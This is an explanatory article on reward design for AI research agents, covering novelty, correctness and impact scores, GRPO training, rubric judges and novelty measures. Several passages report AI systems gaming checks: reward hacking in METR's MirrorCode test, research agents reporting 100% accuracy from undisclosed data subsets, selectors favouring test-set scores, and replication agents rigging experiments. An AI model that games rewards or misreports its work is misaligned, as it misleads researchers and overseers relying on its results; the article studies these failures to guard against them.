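# Reward design for automated research agents: weighting novelty, correctness and impact

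## What the reward of a research agent is for

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments or writes up results with little human direction. Most current agents are large language models (LLMs) with access to tools. The model writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose what to try next. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three phases. The agent first reads the literature and forms a hypothesis, then turns the hypothesis into a workflow and executes it, and finally analyses the result and revises whatever failed. A few agents control laboratory robots, but most experiment only in code and simulation.

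The reward of a research agent defines what counts as good research. It is a number assigned to each output, whether an idea, an experiment or a finished paper. Training adjusts the agent to increase this number, or a search uses it to choose which outputs to keep. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how much numerical weight to give novelty, correctness and impact.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents powered by the company's Claude models working on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and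 designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the near-perfect score was weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a later instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. An outside test that autumn had less encouraging results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that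 the research institute Epoch AI asked frontier models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

In 2026, the work people kept for themselves was mostly judgement. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, and Anthropic counts "research taste" among the remaining human advantages. A reward for a research agent has to express some of that taste as a formula.

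### Three qualities and one number

The formula usually starts from three qualities. Novelty is how much a contribution differs in substance from earlier work. Correctness is whether its claims are true and its evidence supports them. Impact (or significance) is how much later work or practice benefits from it.

The division has a precedent in cognitive science. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) adopts a standard definition of creativity that requires an idea to be both new and valuable. This excludes incremental ideas, which are valuable but not new, as well as new ideas that are arbitrary or incoherent. Value here covers correctness, plausibility, feasibility and usefulness, but it makes sense to separate correctness from impact because results often have one without the other. Many true results are useless, and a false one can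 direct a field's attention for years before someone fails to replicate it.

If N, C and I stand for an output's scores on novelty, correctness and impact, the basic form of the reward R is a weighted sum:

R = w_n N + w_c C + w_i I

The three w's are weights, which set how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. With w_n = 0.3 and w_c = 0.5, an output that loses 0.3 points of correctness breaks even if it gains 0.5 points of novelty. If that trade is unacceptable, a designer can combine the scores differently, for instance by giving no reward below a minimum level of correctness, but the weighted sum is the simplest form and the easiest to reason about.

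Published rewards are often cruder than this. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) trains a model to generate research ideas with a reward that is the unweighted sum of two terms, one for following the required format and one for novelty. The novelty term scores an idea from 0 to 10 on how much it differs from papers retrieved by an online search, and gives a reward if the score exceeds 5. The reward has no term for correctness or impact, so both of those weights are zero in the notation above. One variant in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses an equally weighted average of a score for the final research proposal and a score for the steps that led to it. Both rewards still set relative weights, because omitting the coefficients has the same effect as making them equal.

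### Searching with the number, and training on it

A search leaves the model unchanged. The model produces many candidate outputs, the reward ranks them, and the search keeps the best. An evolutionary search repeatedly alters a population of candidates, scores the altered versions and selects from them. According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), many recent systems take this approach, spending more computation on finding good outputs under a fixed reward.

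Training changes the model itself. Here the usual word for the model is the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs, and the reward determines which outputs become more likely next time. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and later, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, applied at larger scale to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt it works as follows:

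1. Sample a group of outputs from the current policy.
2. Score each one with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
5. Adjust the policy so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent writes four short papers for one prompt. The scores below are illustrative. The table gives the rewards and advantages under two sets of weights, listed in the order novelty, correctness, impact.

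| Output | N | C | I | R with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Advantage | R with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daring, badly supported | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.59 | +0.4 |
| Solid, unoriginal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.2 | 0.41 | −0.3 |
| Strong all round | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | +1.4 | 0.83 | +1.3 |
| Weak all round | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.4 | 0.13 | −1.4 |

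Under the first set of weights, the mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the strong paper's advantage is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 1.4. Swapping the weights on novelty and correctness barely changes the advantages of the strong and weak papers, but it reverses the sign of the other two papers' advantages. Training therefore shifts the policy towards well-supported but unoriginal papers under the first set of weights, and towards original but poorly supported ones under the second.

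A search that keeps only the best paper would have picked the same one under either weighting. So the weights can matter much more in training, where every output in the group contributes to the update, than in a search over the same outputs. They can still change which paper a search picks when no candidate is good on every criterion, which is probably the usual case in research.

Two properties of GRPO bear on what a reward has to get right. The first is that only differences within a group count. A scorer that is two points too generous to every paper does no harm, because the subtraction of the mean removes the error. A scorer that is two points too generous to papers with confident prose does harm, because the error then decides which paper ends up above average. And if all four papers receive the same reward, none of them has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.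 (The division by the standard deviation has a less obvious side effect: it can make the effective weights of the components differ from the stated ones.)

Credit is also coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same value to every token, or word fragment, of an output. If a research log contains one excellent decision and three careless ones, all four get the same credit.

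### Why each quality needs a proxy

A training run may need values of N, C and I for thousands of outputs. Nobody can measure novelty, correctness or impact directly, so each needs a proxy, or measurable stand-in, though for different reasons.

To establish that an idea is new, one would have to compare it with all earlier work, including work in other fields that uses different names for it. In practice, the comparison covers only the papers a search engine retrieves, so an old idea looks new whenever the search misses its source.

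One can partly check correctness by running the code, which makes it look easier to judge. But a program that runs and reports a good score may still depend on a leaked test set or a lucky random seed. Finding out may require an independent replication, which can take about as many resources as the original experiment.

Research agents have to be scored before their work has had an impact. That impact can take a very long time to arrive, and can come from a use quite unlike the intended one. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), an account of a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind, gives the example of the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals and which early computers later needed. A reward for progress towards computing would have given no credit for developing it. Raileanu's stopgap is to let a language model judge what a person would find interesting.

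Zhou and colleagues contrast science with the fields where reinforcement learning has worked. In those fields, the agent gets a clear final signal, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a completed web task. In science, a true discovery can take years, and a single experiment's outcome is a poor guide to whether the research is leading to one. They call a reward function for novelty, impact or reproducibility "a major, unresolved problem".

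People train research agents anyway, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* names two natural sources for the reward: an existing benchmark with verifiable answers, and an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score outputs, often against a rubric (a list of specific requirements). A third option is a reward model, trained to predict the judgements of people or of a research community. The paper takes on a more modest task, replicating published papers, where it is easier to establish that a rubric judge agrees with humans. That choice is sensible, but it sets novelty aside, since a faithful replication is not supposed to contain anything new.

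### What can be scored at each stage

The available proxies depend on how far the work has progressed. When there is only an idea, there are no results to check for correctness, so designers score feasibility, which is whether someone could carry the idea out. They score predicted effectiveness instead of impact, which is a guess at whether the method would beat existing ones. Shahhosseini and colleagues list novelty, feasibility and potential impact as the key metrics for generated ideas.

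A plan gives the judge more to assess. The reward in *COGTRL* (2026) includes a score from 1 to 5 for proposed method steps on each of six dimensions: alignment with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability, feasibility and impact potential. The judge scores all six by reading the steps, without running them. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a pipeline of coding agents under a controlling program, enforces a rubric check at every stage.

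The costs and delays in the table are rough orders of magnitude, except for the one figure with a source.

| Stage | Novelty | Correctness | Impact | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Distance from retrieved papers, or a judge's opinion | Replaced by feasibility | Replaced by predicted effectiveness | A literature search and a few model calls; seconds to minutes |
| Plan | The same, applied to the method as well | Plausibility and testability of the steps | A judge's estimate of potential | Model calls on a longer text; minutes |
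| Executed result | Comparison of the method as built with earlier methods | Whether the code runs and what it measures; repeat runs | Size of the gain on a benchmark | Hours to weeks of computation; about $18,000 for Anthropic's 800-hour project |
| Paper | Comparison of the claims with the literature | Whether the evidence supports the claims; replication | Reviewers' ratings, or predictions of them | Minutes for a judge, weeks or months for human reviewers; replication may cost as much as the experiment |
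| Later uptake | Whether specialists later find a precursor | Whether others reproduce the result | Citations, adoption in practice | Cheap to count, but years late |

Evidence lower in the table is better but scarcer. A training run can use a great many idea scores but few executed experiments, and citations arrive too late to use at all. This is much of the reason it is tempting to train on ideas alone.

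The substitutions in the first row are less exact than they appear. A feasible idea can be tested, but the test may well show it to be false, so a reward that treats feasibility as correctness will favour ideas that are easy to test over ideas that are true. Predicted effectiveness is a similarly imperfect substitute for impact, because a method may perform as its author predicted on a benchmark that nobody needed to improve.

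A policy under training will find such gaps. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early case in which a simulated boat circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. The boat's policy reached this high-scoring behaviour by chance, without any intention to cheat, and training reinforced it.

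Reward hacking remains a problem in more capable systems. In a report covering February and March 2026, which Rogero cites, the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test.

A research agent might earn reward without doing better research, for example by describing an old idea in unfamiliar vocabulary, so that a retrieval system cannot match it to its precursors, or by tuning an experiment until the benchmark number rises. When the reward is used to search among outputs, such an output takes the place of a better one, but a careful reader can still reject it. Training on the reward also gives the output a positive advantage, so the policy produces more like it.

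## Measuring correctness

A research claim can be wrong for many reasons. The code may contain a bug, the experiment may test something other than the claim, or the agent may have reported only the one run in fifty that worked. No automated signal catches all of these errors, so what C measures in the reward depends on which signal the designer picks. The table lists the usual signals, from the strongest evidence that a claim is true to the weakest.

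| Signal | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the one the paper claims |
| Running the experiment | This code, on this data, gives this number | Whether the number supports the claim |
| Replicating a known result | A second attempt gives the same result | Whether both attempts share a flaw |
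| Grading against a rubric | The grader found the listed features | Everything that is not on the list |
| An LLM judge reading the text | The text looks like sound work | Whether the work happened as described |

The strongest signals apply to the fewest claims. A proof checker can't verify the result of a drug trial, whereas a language model can be asked to judge any claim. Anyone who wants a general research agent therefore has to rely on the weaker signals in the lower rows, and most of the evidence is about how well these can substitute for the stronger ones.

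### Proofs and experiments

In formal proof checking, the author writes a theorem and its proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Confident prose can't affect the result, but the program doesn't check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. An agent that writes its own statement can add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or two contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. The program will accept the proof because it is valid, so a person still has to read the statement it proves.

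Checking an empirical claim requires an experiment. Running the agent's code rules out invented results, and a designer can compute a reward directly from the outcome, as Si and colleagues did when they trained a model on an execution reward. But code can run without errors and still produce a result that means very little.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such numbers in two open-source systems that turn a prompt into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to classify sequences of coloured shapes as "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. Because they made the data, they knew the highest expected score for an honest method. If they flipped 20% of the test labels, for example, a method that applied the rule perfectly would score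 only about 80%.

Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in two of its 10 runs at that noise level. In such runs it had used a subset of the data or generated a new dataset, and the paper sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. A check that the code runs and prints the reported number would have passed all of these papers.

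The most important test for reward design examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. Each system uses an internal reward function, a prompted language model that is given the plan, code and results of several candidates. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best in training and validation was also the best on the test set. They then inverted the test scores and changed nothing else. A selector that ignored test results, as good practice requires, would have chosen the same candidates.

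| System | Candidate, by training and validation scores | Chosen, original test scores | Chosen, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst of five | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best of five | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst of five | 0% | 49% |

So both systems favoured methods that did well on the test set, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. This inflates the reported result even if every candidate is legitimate. Suppose that five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 1,000 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five measured accuracies will exceed 80% by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest of 100 by about 3.2 points. An agent can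 produce 100 candidates overnight, and many published improvements are no larger than 3.2 points.

The two systems date from 2025, and a stronger model might disregard the test scores, but withholding them is safer. The selector can use validation results, and the designer can evaluate on the test set once, after the selection.

### Replication as training

Replicating a published result is attractive as a training task because somebody already knows the answer. (Reproduction usually means rerunning the original code on the original data. Replication means obtaining the result afresh, in this case from the paper's description.)

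*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* presents Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks made from 100 well-known papers, and Faraday, an agent trained on 242 of the tasks. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed, internet access, 60 minutes and one-seventh of a GPU. It has to recreate the figure by running the experiment, scaled down where necessary. The training tasks all come from machine learning papers, while the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

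Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim and not on axis ranges or exact values. The judge is a coding agent running GPT-5.5, and it does see the figure. It has ten minutes to inspect the code, the history and the output, and it can rerun the code. It then gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions:

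1. how closely the new figure matches the original;
2. how well the result supports the paper's claim;
3. whether the experiment implements what the paper describes;
4. whether the agent used its computing budget well;
5. whether it acted with scientific integrity.

The reward is the average of the five dimensions, so the matching figure counts for only a fifth of it. The other four are included because an agent can easily produce a matching figure without doing the science. One task came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in a game by exploring, and the figure tests whether those skills transfer to new goals. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made skill library that already contained solutions to the targets, so the figure could not test transfer. In another task, on training a recurrent network to produce precise rhythms, GPT-5.5 used starting values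 and extra loss terms to steer the network to the desired behaviour, then picked a favourable checkpoint. Faraday ran the learning phase in the Voyager task and found a training recipe that worked in the rhythm task.

With averaging, a complete failure of integrity directly lowers the reward by at most 0.2, which an agent could make up by scoring higher on other components. Requiring a minimum integrity score (a gate) would prevent that trade.

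Faraday is Qwen3.6-27B, trained to direct GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Its developers used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and made two changes to handle hour-long tasks. They averaged three of the judge's scores for each attempt to reduce noise, and they had the judge divide credit among the agent's turns, which plain GRPO would credit equally.

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the held-out tasks from other sciences. On the held-out tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Automatic prompt optimisation barely improved GPT-5.5 after 24 rounds and did not close the gap.

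The same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, so how much of this is better science depends on the judge. Holding out papers shows that Faraday did not memorise its tasks, but it may still have learned what earns high scores from this judge. To check, the developers collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers. On tasks chosen because the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed most, the rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.19 for the rubric judge and 0.15 for the simpler one. A correlation of 0.19 means that the rubric judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as a human did. Two humans agreed with each other on only about 65% of pairs (a correlation of 0.30).

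In a second study, researchers reviewed 41 of Faraday's attempts that the judge had rated far better than those of its two rivals. They preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. This supports the judge's ratings when they strongly favor Faraday but, as the developers acknowledge, cannot show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues that replicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A method that owes its lead to a leaked test set or a badly tuned baseline will beat that baseline whenever the comparison is repeated. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small or because it was claimed for more settings than it holds in. Faraday's reward also takes the published figure as its standard, so if the paper is wrong, the agent gets more reward for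 agreeing with it.

### Rubrics for research plans

In many fields, agents have no experiments they can run. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to write better research plans without executing them, grading the plans with rubrics drawn from published papers (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*).

First, Llama-4-Maverick extracts up to three insights from a paper. For each insight, it writes a research goal, a list of 15 things a valid plan must contain, and a reference solution. The goal describes the problem as it stood before the insight. Then Claude-4-Sonnet cuts each list to ten items and keeps the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at two leading conferences.

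The grader is a frozen copy of the model before training, Qwen-3-30B. It can give useful feedback to its own successor because it sees the rubric and the policy does not, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one without it. For each item, the grader also looks for violations of seven general guidelines, for example that the solution should be specific and should have no overlooked flaws. An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation in the relevant part of the plan. The reward is

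R = (satisfied items / all items) − P

where P is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Without the word limit, plans grew longer during training, since a longer plan touches more items and language models tend to favour length anyway. In a test on a smaller policy, both parts of the marking scheme mattered. Judged by Claude-4-Sonnet, its plans satisfied 29.7% of items after training with both, 20.9% without the paper-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

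Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and for 31 of the 33 goals on which all three experts agreed. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. A later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that the trained model's plans were also preferred to those of the much larger Grok-4-Thinking, but by a narrower margin, for 59.6% of goals.

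Experts favoured the trained model in 72.5% of comparisons on soundness and 73.4% on the results they expected the plan to produce, but in only 36.4% on feasibility and 43.7% on how clear the plan was to execute. The grader's scores did not reflect the lower feasibility. Its ratings of the plans' efficiency in cost and effort rose during training, while those from Claude-4-Sonnet, which played no part in the reward, fell. After about step 120, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Plans from later in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have wrongly raised the grader's scores.

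*PaperGym*, a later framework for training on papers, identifies another weakness. If the goal and the rubric come from the same content, a policy can earn reward by paraphrasing the goal. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the goal asks for a "fully automated" and "scalable" framework, and two of the ten rubric items require the framework to be fully automated and scalable. The general guidelines offer some protection, since a bare restatement should fail for lack of detail. The best tests of a plan's quality are items that the goal leaves unstated, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

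The study supports the claim that a rubric from a paper can move a model towards plans that experts consider sounder, for a limited number of training steps. It does not establish that the plans work, because the experts and the grader only read them and nobody carried one out.

### A judge that reads only the text

Without a rubric or the code, a language model has to judge whether a paper is correct by reading it. Luo and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They assembled 200 automated research projects for each of four flaws: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection on test results. Half of each set had the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

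For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, as expected, since the evidence is in the code that splits the data. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws and altered the logs to match, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. Even with full access, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. Still, a designer who already has the logs gives up a lot of accuracy by showing the judge only the paper.

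A hypothesis that hasn't been tested has no experiment logs to check. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) checks hypotheses exactly by using two benchmarks for which other researchers had already trained and recorded every configuration. NAS-Bench-201 covers small neural-network designs, and HPOBench covers the settings used to train a simple network. Each hypothesis has the form "this change helps more when that condition holds", and the recorded results show whether it is true. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true, so one picked at random has an 11% chance of being true.

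Yang and Shi registered their tests in advance. The main one compared two procedures for Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model proposed ten hypotheses directly. In the second, it drafted 30 and then, in a separate call, selected ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. A panel of other language models did no selecting. It rated every possible hypothesis, and Yang and Shi adjusted those ratings to match the actual frequency of truth, which gave them an expected score to compare with:

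R = Σ (T − π)

Here T is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability that the hypothesis is true. This R measures surprise and is separate from the training reward. If the panel gives each of ten hypotheses a 60% chance and eight turn out true, R is 8 − 6 = 2.

Selection raised R by 1.77 per set of ten, but it raised the share of true hypotheses only from 79% to 83%. It mostly helped the model find true hypotheses that the panel had doubted and avoid false ones that the panel had expected to be true. When the second call instead kept the hypotheses most likely to be true, the share was about the same, at 82%, but the gain in R disappeared.

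The result is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns one model on one benchmark and the same hypotheses recur from run to run. Removing the ten hypotheses that contributed most eliminates the gain over the original direct runs. The model also did not clearly follow its instructions. When asked separately, it gave at least a 55% chance to only 27% of the hypotheses it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had discarded. Selection by a language model can evidently improve a set of hypotheses, but nobody yet knows why it did so here.

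Optimising for a judge's ratings can also make hypotheses less likely to be true, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to train on those ratings. Yang and Shi had an optimiser rewrite the instructions for generating hypotheses to raise a language model's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the benchmark and the model generating them. The optimised instructions had banned two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. On HPOBench, the remaining kind was also true less often, at 35% to 43% compared with 80% to 96% under direct generation.

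This result comes from a single set of optimised instructions, so the size of the drop may be unusual. The judge was also asked to rate "quality" rather than truth alone, though quality might reasonably include truth, and the ratings did rise with the number of true hypotheses before optimisation began. That correlation did not prevent the drop once the optimiser started trying to raise the score.

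Real evidence did not always raise the share of true hypotheses either. GPT-6 Astra designed 100 experiments that each took little compute, read the results and then proposed its hypotheses. Its R was higher with the real results than with shuffled or no results, so it was using the information. Compared with direct generation, its share of true hypotheses rose from 90% to 95% on HPOBench but fell from 69% to 50% on NAS-Bench-201.

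### Integrity checks and proxies for rigour

Hullman's argument is about automated peer review, which she calls "a high stakes reward design problem", but the argument also applies directly to training. She distinguishes two uses of automated checks that she thinks researchers have conflated.

Integrity filtering checks whether a work is what it is presented as: whether the supplied data and code reproduce the reported numbers, whether the cited papers exist and whether the text is plagiarised. A paper that fails any of these checks has a basic problem, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. Epistemic filtering uses signs associated with rigour to decide which work is better. These include replication on new data, statistical significance, preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) and agreement across many alternative analyses of the same data.

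Her case against the second use starts from what these signs mean. If 80 of 100 alternative analyses support a claim, the claim does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true, because somebody chose the analyses rather than sampling them at random, and they may all share the same faulty measurement. Preregistration has a similar problem. Using data twice does not by itself invalidate a conclusion, provided that the statistics account for how the analyst reached it, and requiring a plan in advance penalises exploratory work.

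She also argues that when a principal can observe only some of an agent's work, the agent shifts its effort to the part that is observed. Researchers rewarded for robustness checks, for example, will spend less time on theory or on measuring the right thing. A policy under training shifts its effort in the same way.

The case for using the proxies is mainly practical. Human reviewers have too little time, and language models find more flaws when they have specific things to look for. Automation also makes selective reporting easy. Hullman cites an experiment in which an AI analyst, instructed in capital letters to support the hypothesis, searched aggressively for a significant result. Advocates reply that an agent able to try thousands of analyses should have to show thousands. In one model Hullman discusses, the number is about 7,000 for an economics paper, up from about 50 today. A training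 reward also needs some measure of correctness, and Goel and colleagues accept an imperfect grader as long as its scores are generally higher for better work.

Hullman agrees that the signs can carry information, and in an appendix she calculates how much, using a statistical model fitted to 100 replications in psychology. A reviewer has to decide whether to flag each study as fragile, meaning that its effect is small relative to the noise. A reviewer who flags every study would be right 79.4% of the time. This rises to 84.3% if the reviewer knows whether the original result was statistically significant, 86.2% if they know whether an exact replication succeeded, and 92.5% if they know both. If the reviewer instead has to judge whether the study got the direction of the effect right, they are correct 78.3% of the time with or without either signal.

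The gain for direction is zero partly because the decision is yes-or-no. Even after a failed replication, the original direction is still more likely right than wrong, so the reviewer's best choice does not change. A graded reward could still use the change in probability. But the calculation supports her main demand, that anyone proposing a check should state what it is evidence of, for which decision and under what assumptions.

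Her distinction suggests using the two kinds of check differently when rewarding a research agent. Integrity checks suit a pass/fail gate, because no amount of novelty makes up for invented data. Replication and robustness can count toward the score where the designer can say what they indicate about the claim. Preregistration seems the least useful check, since a complete log records every analysis the agent tried and the designer can correct for the number of attempts directly.

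## Measuring novelty

No search covers all earlier work, so a novelty score depends on which work is searched and what counts as the same idea. The three main ways to compute it are to measure the distance between text embeddings, to retrieve related papers for a language model to compare, and to split a proposal into single ideas and check each one against earlier work.

### Distance between embeddings

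An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If e(x) is the embedding of an idea x, and P is a collection of earlier papers, the novelty score is

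N(x) = 1 − max cos(e(x), e(p))

where the maximum runs over every paper p in P. Only the closest paper counts.

A simplified example shows how this can fail. Suppose an embedding had three numbers, for how much a text is about statistics, networks and physics. Paper A estimates how confident a language model is by linking the model's similar answers into a network. Paper B studies coupled oscillators and is unrelated to A. One new proposal copies A's calculation but describes it as resonance between waves. Another uses A's vocabulary to describe a different calculation. The figures are illustrative.

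| Text | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | – | – |
| Paper B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | – | – | – |
| Reworded copy of A | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| New idea in A's vocabulary | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

All four lists have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For the copy and A, this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.48. The copy scores nine times as high as the new idea. The copy's nearest neighbour is also the wrong paper, so a person who checked the closest match would not find the source. Real embedding models handle paraphrase much better, but two descriptions of one method can still share very little wording.

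There is also some evidence of the opposite error, where original work looks old. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave language models the papers that had inspired published studies, asked for new research questions, and compared these with the questions the original researchers had pursued. The human questions were closer to the source papers than those of all six models, under two different embedding models. With one of them, the average similarity was 0.61 for the human questions and 0.59 for GPT-5.5's. Embedding distance would therefore rank the human questions as slightly less novel, although experts found them less obvious. Part of the closeness comes from the design, since the source papers were the ones the original researchers had built on.

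### New compared with what

The collection P can instead consist of the agent's own earlier outputs, in which case the same formula measures how much the agent repeats itself. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used it this way on 4,000 ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated for each of seven topics, discarding any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. About 200 per topic remained, even though the prompt listed the previous titles and asked the model not to repeat them.

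AI-generated ideas remain less varied than human ones even after near-duplicates are removed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran a smaller version of the same procedure and compared the titles of the surviving proposals with those of human papers on the same topics. The AI-generated titles were 0.76 times as spread out as the human ones, measured by average squared distance from the centre of each group.

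Surprise is a different quantity again. It compares a result with what an informed observer expected, as Yang and Shi's panel score did for hypotheses. One common definition, Bayesian surprise, is the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the result. If b is the probability given to a claim before and a the probability after, the distance in bits is

a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

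A result that moves the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 90% has a surprise of about 2.5 bits, while one that moves it from 80% to 90% has a surprise of about 0.05 bits. A designer can only estimate this surprise before an experiment, because calculating it requires the result.

The three quantities often disagree about the same piece of work:

| Output | Difference from the literature | Difference from the agent's earlier outputs | Surprise |
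|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth version of one unpublished idea | High | Low | Depends on the result |
| Textbook method the agent has not proposed before | Low | High | Low |
| First failed replication of a famous result | Low | High | High |

An agent rewarded for difference from the literature can submit the same unpublished idea repeatedly and be rewarded each time. If the reward is for difference from earlier outputs, the agent can collect it by restating textbook results one after another. Rewarding surprise favours tests of things people are sure about, even tests that use no new method. Designers who want variety usually penalise similarity between outputs during training, which has its own side effects.

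### Searching for precedents

A search engine and a language model can catch some of the reworded copies that embeddings miss. In the pipeline that Si and colleagues built, the check works as follows:

1. A language model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and uses each round of results to write the next query.
2. The search stops after 100 papers or ten rounds.
3. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten closest.
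4. It compares the proposal with each of the ten, and the pipeline discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

This check removes only about 1% of proposals. To test whether it misses copies, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 papers as new proposals and measured how many of these copies each method detected.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
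|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models recognised a copy fairly reliably when given the source, and most of the misses occurred because the search hadn't found it. GPT-4o did better from memory, probably because it had written the copies. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, detected none of the 36 copies that the researchers gave them. The test set contained only copies, so the figures don't show how often each method would wrongly reject an original idea.

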